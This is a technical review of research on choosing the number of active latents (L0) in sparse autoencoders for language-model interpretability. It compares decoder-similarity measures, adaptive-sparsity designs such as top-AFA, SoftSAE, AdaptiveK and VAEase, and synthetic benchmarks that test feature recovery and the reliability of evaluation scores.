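The trained autoencoders are consistent with this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the BatchTopK autoencoders relied much more on their encoder biases, which also varied more between latents. JumpReLU's thresholds spread further apart as L0 rose, which may be why its latents seemed to degrade less at a high L0. They note that BatchTopK's threshold receives no gradient during training, so it cannot adjust together with the encoder.

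For BatchTopK, then, the minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$ is probably a compromise among latents that would each do best at a different L0, and it probably also depends on how the measure weights them. This could explain why $c_{\text{dec}}$ and the projection measure indicate slightly different L0 values, as the researchers suggest.

### Do most public autoencoders have too low an L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed all the autoencoders that are listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing their latents, and have an L0 recorded in SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading sparse autoencoders. Most had an L0 below 100, whereas they estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have an L0 that is too low.

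Researchers still use such autoencoders. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, uses two autoencoders with 131,072 latents each to study how models represent literary style and emotion. The one for Llama 3.1 8B has an L0 of 50, and the one for Gemma 2 9B has an L0 of 81. Google recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for Gemma 3 4B, which would also be far too low if the estimate for Gemma 2 2B applied to that model.

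The survey is good evidence of which L0 values people use, but weaker evidence that those values are wrong. The public autoencoders come from different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and the right L0 should vary with all three. Comparing them all with one layer of one model could therefore exaggerate the problem for some and understate it for others. Firmer support for the conclusion would require sweeps on the models and layers where people use these autoencoders most.

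Sweeping L0 takes a lot of compute. At the training length that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used, testing ten L0 values for one layer takes 5 billion tokens. Doing this for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would mean training 260 autoencoders and then discarding most of them. The researchers say that the compute required kept them from running sweeps at every layer, although they see no reason to expect other layers to behave differently.

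### Searching for L0 during training

A cheaper alternative would be to adjust L0 within a single training run until $c_{\text{dec}}$ stops falling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a method for this. Every 100 training steps, it changes L0 by a small amount and checks how the measure has changed since the last check, using an average over ten steps to reduce noise. The estimated slope is

$$\frac{dm}{dL_0} \approx \frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{\delta_{L_0}} ,$$

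where $m_t$ is the averaged measure at check $t$ and $\delta_{L_0}$ is the change in L0. The method passes this slope to Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, which moves L0 towards lower values of the measure.

The search has to start with L0 too high and come down, because too low an L0 can damage the latents permanently, as the earlier experiments showed. But the curve is nearly flat just above the correct value, so the slope gives little guidance there. To keep L0 moving down through the flat region, the researchers add a nudge equal to a tenth of the slope's size. In a flat region the slope estimates are mostly noise. If they alternate between +1 and −1, they average to zero, but with the nudge they become +1.1 and −0.9, and their average of +0.1 makes Adam lower L0. (The formula in the paper subtracts the nudge instead, which would make an ordinary minimiser raise L0. This may be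 an error only in the text and not in the code.)

Changes in L0 also take many steps to affect the measure, so the search can overshoot the right value or oscillate around it. The delay causes another problem, which the researchers don't discuss. If the measure is already falling because the autoencoder is still improving, the formula attributes the fall to the latest change in L0, and the search keeps moving L0 in the same direction whether or not that direction is right.

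The method worked very well on synthetic data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, which the researchers say limits its usefulness. The starting L0, the size of the nudge, the learning rate and the limits on how fast L0 can change all had a large effect. Someone using the method would have to choose these settings instead of L0, and would need a sweep to check them.

### Other reasons why latents point alike

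No independent replication or direct criticism of $c_{\text{dec}}$ seems to have appeared by October 2026, but several recent results are relevant to its main assumption, that similar directions are a sign of mixing.

Latents with one clear meaning can be similar too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares latents that respond to a single token with latents that respond to several unrelated things. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the average cosine between single-token latents was 4.7 times as high as between the others, and 7.5 times as high as in a stricter selection of the most mixed latents. This is one layer of a small model, and the latents there may just reflect how the model arranges its vocabulary. But if a change in L0 produced more single-token latents, $c_{\text{dec}}$ could rise while the dictionary became easier to interpret.

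Splitting and absorption also make decoder directions more alike. In the earlier base64 example, the latents for letters and digits both contain the "base64" feature at twice the strength of their own letter or digit feature, so their cosine is 0.8. In the absorption experiment, the specific latent pointed along $f_0 + f_1$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent. A rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ caused by absorption would be a useful warning, but raising L0 might not remove the absorption, since Chanin and colleagues found it at every L0 they tested.

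Pairs of latents with similar decoder directions occur at all L0 values. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) looked for pairs that seem to split the role of a single latent, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 but very little overlap in the tokens on which they fire. At least one such pair appeared in 56% of autoencoders with an L0 below 50, 43% of those between 50 and 200, and 30% of those above 200. However, these pairs made up only 2.6% to 3.8% of the pairs with similar decoder directions in each range, with no steady trend as L0 rose.

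Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in Google's autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer that produced the estimate of 200 to 250. The similarities were much higher than for random directions, and in some autoencoders between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. The researchers were looking for signs that many latents tile one curved concept, and found that such extreme cases were rare in this model but more common in Inception-v1, an older image-recognition network.

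A few near-duplicates hardly affect $c_{\text{dec}}$, because the average covers 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 latents. Even a dictionary full of duplicates can have a very low $c_{\text{dec}}$. For example, copying each of 2,304 perpendicular directions 14 times gives 32,256 latents. Each latent is identical to 13 others and perpendicular to the rest, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is about 0.0004, compared with 0.017 for the same number of random, distinct directions. Training is unlikely to produce this dictionary, but the example shows that a lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't always mean a better dictionary. It is safer to compare autoencoders that differ only in L0 than to compare different widths or designs.

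The measure also ignores the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that decoder similarity and firing similarity can vary independently, even when reconstruction is perfect. Two latents can have the same direction and uncorrelated activity, or perpendicular directions and perfectly correlated activity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a latent has the correct direction but almost never fires for its feature because competing latents are activated instead. Across two autoencoders, how well a latent's direction matched its target had a correlation of 0.66 with how specific the effect of removing the latent was. An autoencoder could therefore have a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ and still contain latents that fail to fire when they should.

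## Can the number of active latents be computed from the activation itself?

Comparing decoders or code lengths means training many autoencoders and discarding most of them. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule meant to avoid this. The rule uses the length of each activation to estimate how strongly its latents should fire in total, then activates latents until they reach that total. But on GPT-2, it activated about 2,000 latents per token at its recommended setting, and the number changed with a coefficient that the method adds to the training loss.

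### From the length of an activation to the strength of its latents

Suppose that an activation $x$ is exactly a sum of dictionary directions $d_i$ of length one, with latent values $a_i$. Its squared length is

$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j \cos(d_i, d_j) .$$

The second sum contains the cross terms, one for each ordered pair of active latents. If the directions are perpendicular, the cross terms are zero and the formula is Pythagoras's theorem. If they are nearly perpendicular, the cross terms may be small enough to ignore, and then $\|a\| \approx \|x\|$. Lee and colleagues call this estimate approximate feature activation, or AFA.

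The estimate gives a total strength, not a count. An activation with a squared length of 25 could come from one latent with a value of 5 or from 25 latents with a value of 1. Getting a count also requires knowing how strong a typical feature is. In the 50-feature synthetic data, the average squared strength is about 1.02, so an average squared length of 11.2 would give the true L0 of 11, but nobody knows the typical strength of a language model's features.

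### How large are the cross terms?

The table shows the squared length of an activation when every active latent has a value of 1 and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.05 or −0.05. Random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activation space typically have cosines of about 0.04 or −0.04.

| Active latents | Sum of squared values | Squared length if every cosine is +0.05 | Typical squared length if the signs are random |
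|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.5 | 9.3 to 10.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 172.5 | 46.5 to 53.5 |

With $k$ active latents there are $k(k-1)$ cross terms. If they all have the same sign, the relative error is $0.05(k-1)$, which reaches 245% at 50 latents. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the relative error stays near 7%. The estimate therefore depends on cancellation, which mixing can prevent because latents that share part of a common feature have positive cosines and may also fire together.

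Lee and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't rely on cancellation:

$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{1+\varepsilon(h-1)} \;\le\; \|a\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|x\|^2}{1-\varepsilon(h-1)} .$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents and $\varepsilon$ is the dictionary's mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. The bound is very loose for real dictionaries. With 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.035 by a standard result on packing directions, so $\varepsilon(h-1)$ is at least 429. The lower limit is then less than 1/400 of the squared length, and there is no upper limit because its denominator is negative. Replacing $h$ with the number of active latents tightens the bound, since inactive latents add no cross terms, but with 32 active latents there is still no upper limit.

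### An error measure for trained autoencoders

By rearranging the bound, Lee and colleagues get a score for how badly the two lengths disagree on a given input:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LBO}} = \frac{\big|\,\|x\|^2 - \|a\|^2\,\big|}{(h-1)\,\|a\|^2} .$$

They interpret the score as the smallest mutual coherence a dictionary could have and still rebuild the activation from these latent values. For an activation with a squared length of 100 and an autoencoder with 12,288 latents, the score is 0.000027 if the squared latent values add up to 150, and 0.000081 if they add up to 50. Both are far below 0.035, so neither rules out any dictionary of this size. The score is more useful as a relative measure of mismatch, but it is higher when the sum is too low than when it is too high by the same amount, and doubling the width halves it for the same mismatch.

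Lee and colleagues applied the score to public autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, using 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. Across layers, the score broadly followed the reconstruction error, but it ranked the best and worst layers differently. For some autoencoders it also varied a lot between inputs, which they take as a sign that training had not converged.

### Adding latents until the lengths match

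The activation function that they propose, top-AFA, chooses the latents for each token in four steps:

1. Subtract a learned bias from the activation and measure the length of what remains. This is the target.
2. Compute all the latent values, and multiply each by the length of its decoder direction.
3. Sort them from largest to smallest and add up their squares one at a time.
4. Stop where the square root of the running total is closest to the target, and set all the other latents to zero.

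For example, suppose two tokens both have a target of 5. If the largest values for the first token are 4, 3 and 1, the rule keeps two latents, because 4² + 3² = 5². If the second token has values of 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, the rule keeps five. The rule therefore keeps more latents for a token whose strength is spread over many of them.

The training loss has no sparsity penalty. Instead it has an extra term, $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}(\|a\| - \|x\|)^2$, which pushes the two lengths together.

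### Results on GPT-2

Lee and colleagues trained autoencoders with 12,288 latents on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2. They compared top-AFA with TopK and BatchTopK at nine values of $k$ from 32 to 8,192. The table shows top-AFA's L0 and normalised reconstruction error for five weights of the extra loss term.

| $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$ | Layer 6: L0 | Error | Layer 7: L0 | Error | Layer 8: L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
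| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 | 2,384 | 0.00027 | 2,419 | 0.00017 |
| 1/24 | 2,132 | 0.00021 | 2,180 | 0.00025 | 2,196 | 0.00017 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 | 2,067 | 0.00023 | 2,104 | 0.00021 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 | 1,930 | 0.00020 | 1,973 | 0.00018 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.13 | 1,534 | 0.0048 | 1,579 | 0.0033 |

They report that top-AFA had the lowest error of all the methods on layers 6 and 8, but the margins are tiny. On layer 6 its best error was 0.000164, and BatchTopK reached 0.000165 with half as many active latents. On layer 8 its best result came from a weight of 1/24. At 1/32, the weight they recommend, it did worse than TopK with $k = 1{,}024$. They also say that top-AFA beat the limit implied by OpenAI's scaling law, but that law holds only for small L0.

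At an L0 of 2,000, a sixth of the dictionary fires on every token to describe an activation of only 768 numbers. With that many active latents, many combinations of their values rebuild the same activation, and matching its length adds only one equation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this L0 is much higher than most people consider practical. When they trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 2,000, the activations' projections onto the latents were widely spread, as they were at an L0 of 10, which they interpret as a sign of mixing. Gemma's activations have three times as many dimensions as GPT-2's, so an L0 of 2,000 is even more extreme for GPT-2.

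The rule probably encourages a high L0. It limits the sum of the squared values, and training can fit more latents under that limit by making each value smaller. An activation of length 5 allows 25 latents with a value of 1 or 2,500 latents with a value of 0.1. The extra latents can lower the reconstruction error, and the loss doesn't penalize them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that the weight of the extra term may control L0, and the table supports them. On layer 6, reducing the weight from 1/16 to 1/128 lowered L0 from 2,344 to 315. At 1/128, the error was twice that of BatchTopK with only 32 active latents. Lee and colleagues chose 1/32 because it is a common weight for auxiliary losses, and say they don't know why other values work less well. Top-AFA therefore replaces $k$ with another coefficient whose effect on L0 is harder to predict.

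### What a matching length can hide

Even a perfect match doesn't mean that the right latents fired. The table uses two perpendicular features of strength 1 and the faulty dictionaries from earlier examples.

| Input | Active latents | Sum of squared values | Squared length of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | One correct latent for each | 2 | 2 |
| Both features | One latent along $f_1 + f_2$ | 2 | 2 |
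| Both features | Only the correct latent for $f_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| Both features | Only a mixed latent, 0.6 of $f_1$ to 0.4 of $f_2$ | 1.92 | 2 |
| $f_1$ alone | Latents along $f_1 - 0.5f_2$ and $f_2$ | 1.5 | 1 |

The second row describes both absorption and a dictionary that has memorised combinations, and it passes the test exactly. In the next two rows L0 is too low, and the mixed latent comes much closer to the right length than the correct latent does. This happens because, when the active latents are perpendicular and each value is the activation's projection onto its latent, the gap between the two squared lengths equals the reconstruction error, so comparing lengths has the same bias towards mixing as minimising that error.

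In the last row, the reconstruction error is zero, but the two latents partly cancel each other, so their squared values add up to more than the activation's squared length. A length check can therefore detect some of the wrong dictionaries that a high L0 allows, even when reconstruction is perfect.

### Learning a different count for each token

Lee and colleagues' method is not the only one that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. A method that predicted the right number for each token would avoid the mixing that a fixed $k$ causes, and would go further than BatchTopK, where the trainer still sets the average. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the matches between tokens and latents as a limited resource to distribute, which does not determine how large the total should be.

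In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue that the variation in the number of active latents under BatchTopK is largely incidental, because several high values may reflect redundancy or noise rather than several concepts. They train a small extra network to predict a count $\hat{k}$ for each input, up to a maximum that the trainer chooses. Training uses a smooth version of TopK so that this network can learn from the reconstruction error. It switches to ordinary TopK in the last phase, because the smooth version can let latents with tiny weights carry information. In their examples, an image of one object on a plain background gets a low count, while images with text or several objects get high counts.

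The extra network would activate the whole dictionary if nothing stopped it, so the loss includes the penalty

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\big) .$$

SoftSAE's penalty is close to zero while the average number of active latents is well below a target $k$, and it rises steadily above the target. Since extra latents lower the reconstruction error, training settles near $k$. SoftSAE learns how to distribute the active latents across activations, but the person training it still chooses the target average, the maximum, the penalty's weight and its sharpness $\beta$.

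Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, base the count on how complex the text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rate 250,000 texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. A linear probe then learned to predict the rating from the activation at a text's last token. On Pythia-70M, a small open language model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. The predicted rating $c$ sets the count:

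$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}} .$$

AdaptiveK uses 95 latents for a text with a predicted rating of 3.2 and 298 for one with a predicted rating of 9.2. At the same L0, it had a lower reconstruction error than seven other designs on several language models. All of these autoencoders were trained on 250,000 activations, 1/2,000 of the number the standard benchmark uses, so the advantage might not last in longer training.

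The limits of 20 and 320 come from the researchers, and the upper one largely determines L0. They varied it on Gemma 2 2B:

| Largest allowed count | Average count | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 480 | 313 | 0.768 |
| 640 | 415 | 0.789 |

As the maximum L0 rises, the average stays at about two thirds of it and reconstruction keeps improving, as it does with a higher $k$ in TopK. The user therefore still has to choose L0 by setting the maximum, although Yao and colleagues say that their method removes the need for extensive tuning. The rating is also an indirect guide to the number of features in a single token, because it measures how demanding the whole text is for a reader. A comma in a physics paper could get a high count.

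### Letting noise switch latents off

Another approach is to use a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to each latent's value during training and learns how much noise each latent gets. This doesn't by itself remove the need to set the sparsity level. The autoencoders in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, add noise to a TopK design with $k$ fixed at 256, for activations of 512 numbers.

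*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further with VAEase, a design with no $k$ and no penalty weight. The loss penalizes each latent for differing from pure noise, so a latent that doesn't help to reconstruct the input turns into pure noise. VAEase then multiplies each latent by $1 - \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is its noise level on that input. This removes useless latents, whose $\sigma$ is near 1, and leaves useful ones, whose $\sigma$ is near 0, almost unchanged. Training also estimates the typical size of the reconstruction error, which the trainer had to choose in the coding argument. That size determines how much a latent must improve the reconstruction to outweigh its penalty.

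They tested VAEase on synthetic points from several low-dimensional surfaces, to see whether the number of latents used for each surface matched its dimension.

| | Three flat surfaces | Four curved surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| TopK, with $k$ equal to the largest dimension | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

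TopK used more than $k$ latents per surface because it activated different latents for different points on the same surface. On about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model, VAEase had an error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active latents, while TopK had an error of 45.1 with 30 active latents.

VAEase comes closest to removing the free setting, but these results don't show that it finds the true L0. The synthetic points always use every dimension of their surface, whereas features in a language model turn on and off separately. Lu and colleagues prove that the best solutions use the right number of latents if the dictionary has at least as many latents as the total number of dimensions across all the surfaces. If features combine freely, each combination is a separate surface. With 100 features that occur two at a time, there are 4,950 planes with 9,900 dimensions in total, so the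 proof only covers dictionaries with at least 9,900 latents, although 100 would be enough.

The researchers also compared only the number of active latents on the Pythia data and did not examine what the latents meant. The latents' values never become exactly zero, so the researchers had to separate active from inactive latents with a threshold computed from the spread of the values.

VAEase and top-AFA are both presented as working without a tuned sparsity level, but VAEase used about 22 latents per token on the Pythia model and top-AFA used about 2,000 on GPT-2. The two experiments used different models and training methods, but a 90-fold gap is hard to explain if both methods measure the number of features in the activations.

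## Do the right settings recover the features when these are known?

We can't check whether 22 or 2,000 active latents is closer to correct for a language model, because its true features are unknown. They are known in synthetic data, but the experiments on L0 described so far used at most 50 features. Three papers from 2026 use larger or harder synthetic data. In one, most autoencoder designs recovered less than a tenth of the features even with L0 and width set to their true values. Another shows that several scores for comparing autoencoders on language models do not always reveal such a failure.

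### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mentioned earlier, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. For each input, one number per feature is drawn from a standard bell curve, and the feature is present if its number is above that feature's threshold. A feature that should be present in 5% of inputs has a threshold of 1.64, because 5% of the curve lies above that value. The numbers partly depend on 25 shared random factors, so some pairs of features occur together more often than chance and others less often.

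A hierarchy then removes some of the features drawn. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees with 10,880 features in total, and each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, and at most one of the four can be present at a time, just as a dog can't be both a poodle and a golden retriever. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. The specified frequencies fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

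The directions are nearly random. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, would be about as crowded as these. The other choices in the setup give a true L0 of 34.

They trained five designs on these data, each with 4,096 latents and L0 values from 15 to 45. They deliberately made the dictionary too narrow because they believe language models always have more features than an autoencoder has latents. Two scores measure recovery. For the direction score, they pair each latent with a different feature and average the cosines of the pairs. For the firing score, they treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and average the F1 scores.

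### Which L0 recovers the most?

A Matryoshka autoencoder had the best firing score, about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain information that a linear classifier can extract but the autoencoders miss.

At a higher L0, the latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often on inputs without them, as in the first-letter experiments on Gemma. Suppose 100 inputs contain a feature. A latent that fires on 85 inputs, 83 of which contain the feature, has an F1 score of 0.90. If a higher L0 makes it fire on 130 inputs, 97 of which contain the feature, its score falls to 0.84.

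The researchers used an L0 of 25 in their further experiments and call it a good setting for most designs. They don't give the true L0 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents, but it can be estimated from the feature frequencies they specify. After adjusting for the rule that only one sibling can be present, these frequencies add up to about 34 for all the features, which matches the reported figure, and about 25 for the 4,096 most common. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which a dictionary of 25 latents for 50 features was cleanest when its L0 matched that of the features it could cover.

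However, the two recovery scores don't identify 25 as the best L0. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin plots both against L0 for the same five designs. For four of them, the firing score was highest at 15, the lowest L0 tested, and fell as L0 increased. The Matryoshka design's firing score peaked at about 25 to 30. The direction score rose gently with L0 or levelled off. Choosing L0 by the firing score would therefore mean a low value for most designs, and the direction score gives little reason to stop at 25.

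The missing latents may explain why the firing score starts to fall so early. About 9 of the 34 features in an average input have no latent of their own but still affect the readings of the other latents. Some of the 25 active latents would then be responding to this interference.

### Better reconstruction without the features

One of the five designs, Matching Pursuit, has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used $k$ latents. Ramírez and Sapiro chose the elements for their image patches with a similar step-by-step method.

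Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor recovery scores. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536 and trained every design at an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As expected, the other four designs reconstructed the data less accurately when the features overlapped more. Matching Pursuit reconstructed it more accurately, but its direction and firing scores fell.

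A rough calculation shows how this can happen. After the first few picks, the remainder consists largely of features that have no latent. If it points in a random direction, the best match among 4,096 random directions would remove about 5% of the remaining squared error in 256 dimensions and just under 1% in 1,536 dimensions. Picking a wrong latent therefore always reduces the error a little, and reduces it more when the latents are packed into fewer dimensions. An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents in one pass, so it has less opportunity to pick wrong ones this way.

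This problem differs from the mixing described earlier, where a low L0 favoured wrong directions, because here L0 was about right for the width. Criteria that compare autoencoders by error at equal L0, or by L0 at equal error, as description length does, would favour Matching Pursuit at any L0 where it has this advantage.

The ranking of the designs was stable when the researchers varied the correlations, firing rates, strengths and tree depth. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction for most designs and slightly lowered the firing scores, as mixing would. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features, or how much correlation and hierarchy, would be realistic. Their data also contain no curved concepts.

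### When both settings match the data

The dictionaries in SynthSAEBench were too narrow, which could entirely explain their imperfect recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed that explanation by using as many latents as features. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. The features were independent, which should make recovery easier.

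All the features were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 7% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 9% |
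| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

The fourth design, Matryoshka, also failed. The autoencoders explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations, so their reconstruction gave little sign of failure. That much explained variance is easy to reach in 100 dimensions. By the same kind of estimate as for Matching Pursuit, 20 directions picked greedily from 3,200 random ones would explain roughly 90%.

The percentages for unequal frequencies somewhat overstate the failure on a typical input. BatchTopK recovered almost only the most common features. If its 297 recovered features were exactly the 297 most common, they would make up about 60% of the features present in an average input. By the same reasoning, TopK's 43% would make up about 99%. The remaining features seldom appear in an autoencoder's inputs, but they could include the concepts that a user most wants to find.

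### Why the failure depends on the design

The first difficulty is interference. Suppose an autoencoder already had the right directions and read each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. A present feature would give a reading of about 1, while readings for absent features would vary around zero, typically by about 0.48. Of the roughly 3,180 absent features, about 55 would read above 1 by chance, compared with about 10 of the 20 present features. If the autoencoder kept the 20 largest readings, about 7 of those features would actually be present.

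TopK succeeds despite this much interference, so recovery is possible. Training adjusts a direction using many inputs, so errors on individual inputs can average out. The data contained enough information and the settings were right, so the difference must come from how the designs train.

A possible reason is that BatchTopK and JumpReLU apply the same cutoffs to long and short activations, while TopK uses 20 latents whatever the length. Interference is stronger in longer activations. In the calculation above, a cutoff that lets through 20 readings on average would let through about 3 absent features in an activation 14% shorter than average, and about 33 in one 14% longer. Deviations of this size are typical in these data, so BatchTopK and JumpReLU would learn disproportionately from the noisiest inputs.

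Plain TopK did not do worse than BatchTopK in this experiment, although the theorem on L0 suggested it would because the number of features varies between inputs. The theorem is about whether training stays at the correct dictionary once it is there, and BatchTopK never got close to that dictionary.

The data are also probably more crowded than a language model's activations. If all features are equally strong, the interference in one reading is typically a fraction $\sqrt{L_0/d}$ of a feature's strength, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This fraction is 0.45 here and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench, and it would be about 0.3 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B if the estimated L0 of 200 to 250 is right. Korznikov and colleagues matched the number of latents per dimension to common practice, but that doesn't account for this difference. Their experiment proves that correct settings are not always enough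 to recover the features, though recovery rates may be higher in language models.

They also ran their four designs on the SynthSAEBench data, with $k$ at 20 and 100. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent.

| Design | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

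The true L0 of 34 lies between the values in the two columns. Every design found better directions at three times the true L0 than at about 40% below it. Because the table has only two L0 values, the best could still be near 34, but the comparison supports the earlier finding that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high.

The ranking is harder to interpret. Matryoshka came last in these runs, although it had the best recovery scores in *SynthSAEBench*. That paper measures recovery by pairing latents with features one to one, while this table uses the nearest latent for each feature. Differences in training could also matter. If two groups using the same synthetic data disagree about which design is best, an L0 recommendation from either group may hold only for its own training method.

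### Partly random dictionaries on language models

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues couldn't measure recovery, so they compared trained autoencoders with partly random versions. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to stay within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

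They tested these on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, at L0 values from 80 to 320. The table shows BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
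| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people in Paris speak French. In the description test, a language model describes latents and predicts where they fire. The trained version scored 0.90 on this test, and the version close to its random start scored 0.88.

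The researchers conclude that the random versions match trained autoencoders, but their own statistics are more mixed. The trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. In the BatchTopK results above, the version close to its random start scored closest to the trained one on every test except sparse probing, where the random decoder scored closer.

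The version close to its random start is also less random than it seems. A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any other chosen direction, while unrelated directions in Gemma typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov's group calculates that such a latent has almost no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but it could still contain a large component of one.

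Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution when choosing L0 by these tests. A dictionary of random decoder directions scores 0.69 on sparse probing and a trained one scores 0.72, so a similar difference between dictionaries trained at different L0 values is weak evidence that one has recovered more features. TopK's advantage on synthetic data also disappeared on Gemma, where its partly random versions again came close to the trained one.

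### Can the usual scores detect a better dictionary?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examines the tests in SAEBench. He built synthetic versions of three of them, sparse probing and two tests that remove latents, and ran them on 35 autoencoders trained on the SynthSAEBench data. He added a perfect autoencoder, or oracle, whose decoder contains the 4,096 most common true directions and whose encoder returns their true strengths. He also added three damaged autoencoders, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. A reliable test should rank the oracle first, the damaged autoencoders last, and the other 35 roughly in order of their recovery scores.

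Sparse probing did best. With 16 latents per classifier, its ranking had a correlation of 0.49 with the direction score when the concept was a single feature, and 0.87 when it was a combination of features. It agreed much less with the firing score, with correlations from −0.22 to 0.51, because each classifier learns its own threshold for a latent, so weak firing in the wrong places has little effect on the result. Like the direction score, the probing score therefore drops little when L0 is high.

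For single features, the test also barely distinguishes between the autoencoders. Nearly all of them reached an accuracy above 0.99, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The other two tests were much worse:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for instance because all the doctors in its training data were men. It then removes the latents most linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. When Chanin removed 500 latents instead of the usual 10, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64.
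- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents linked to one class and checks whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the others. At the usual setting, its correlation with the direction score was about zero.

On Gemma 2 2B, some versions of both scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test. Targeted probe perturbation also provided some of the evidence for the Matryoshka level weights described earlier, and that evidence is now weaker.

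He then applied two of the damaged controls to one of Google's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which has 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125. The wider probing test in the table uses 113 datasets, while the standard one uses five.

| Version | Sparse probing | Wider probing test | Description test | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
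| Random, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

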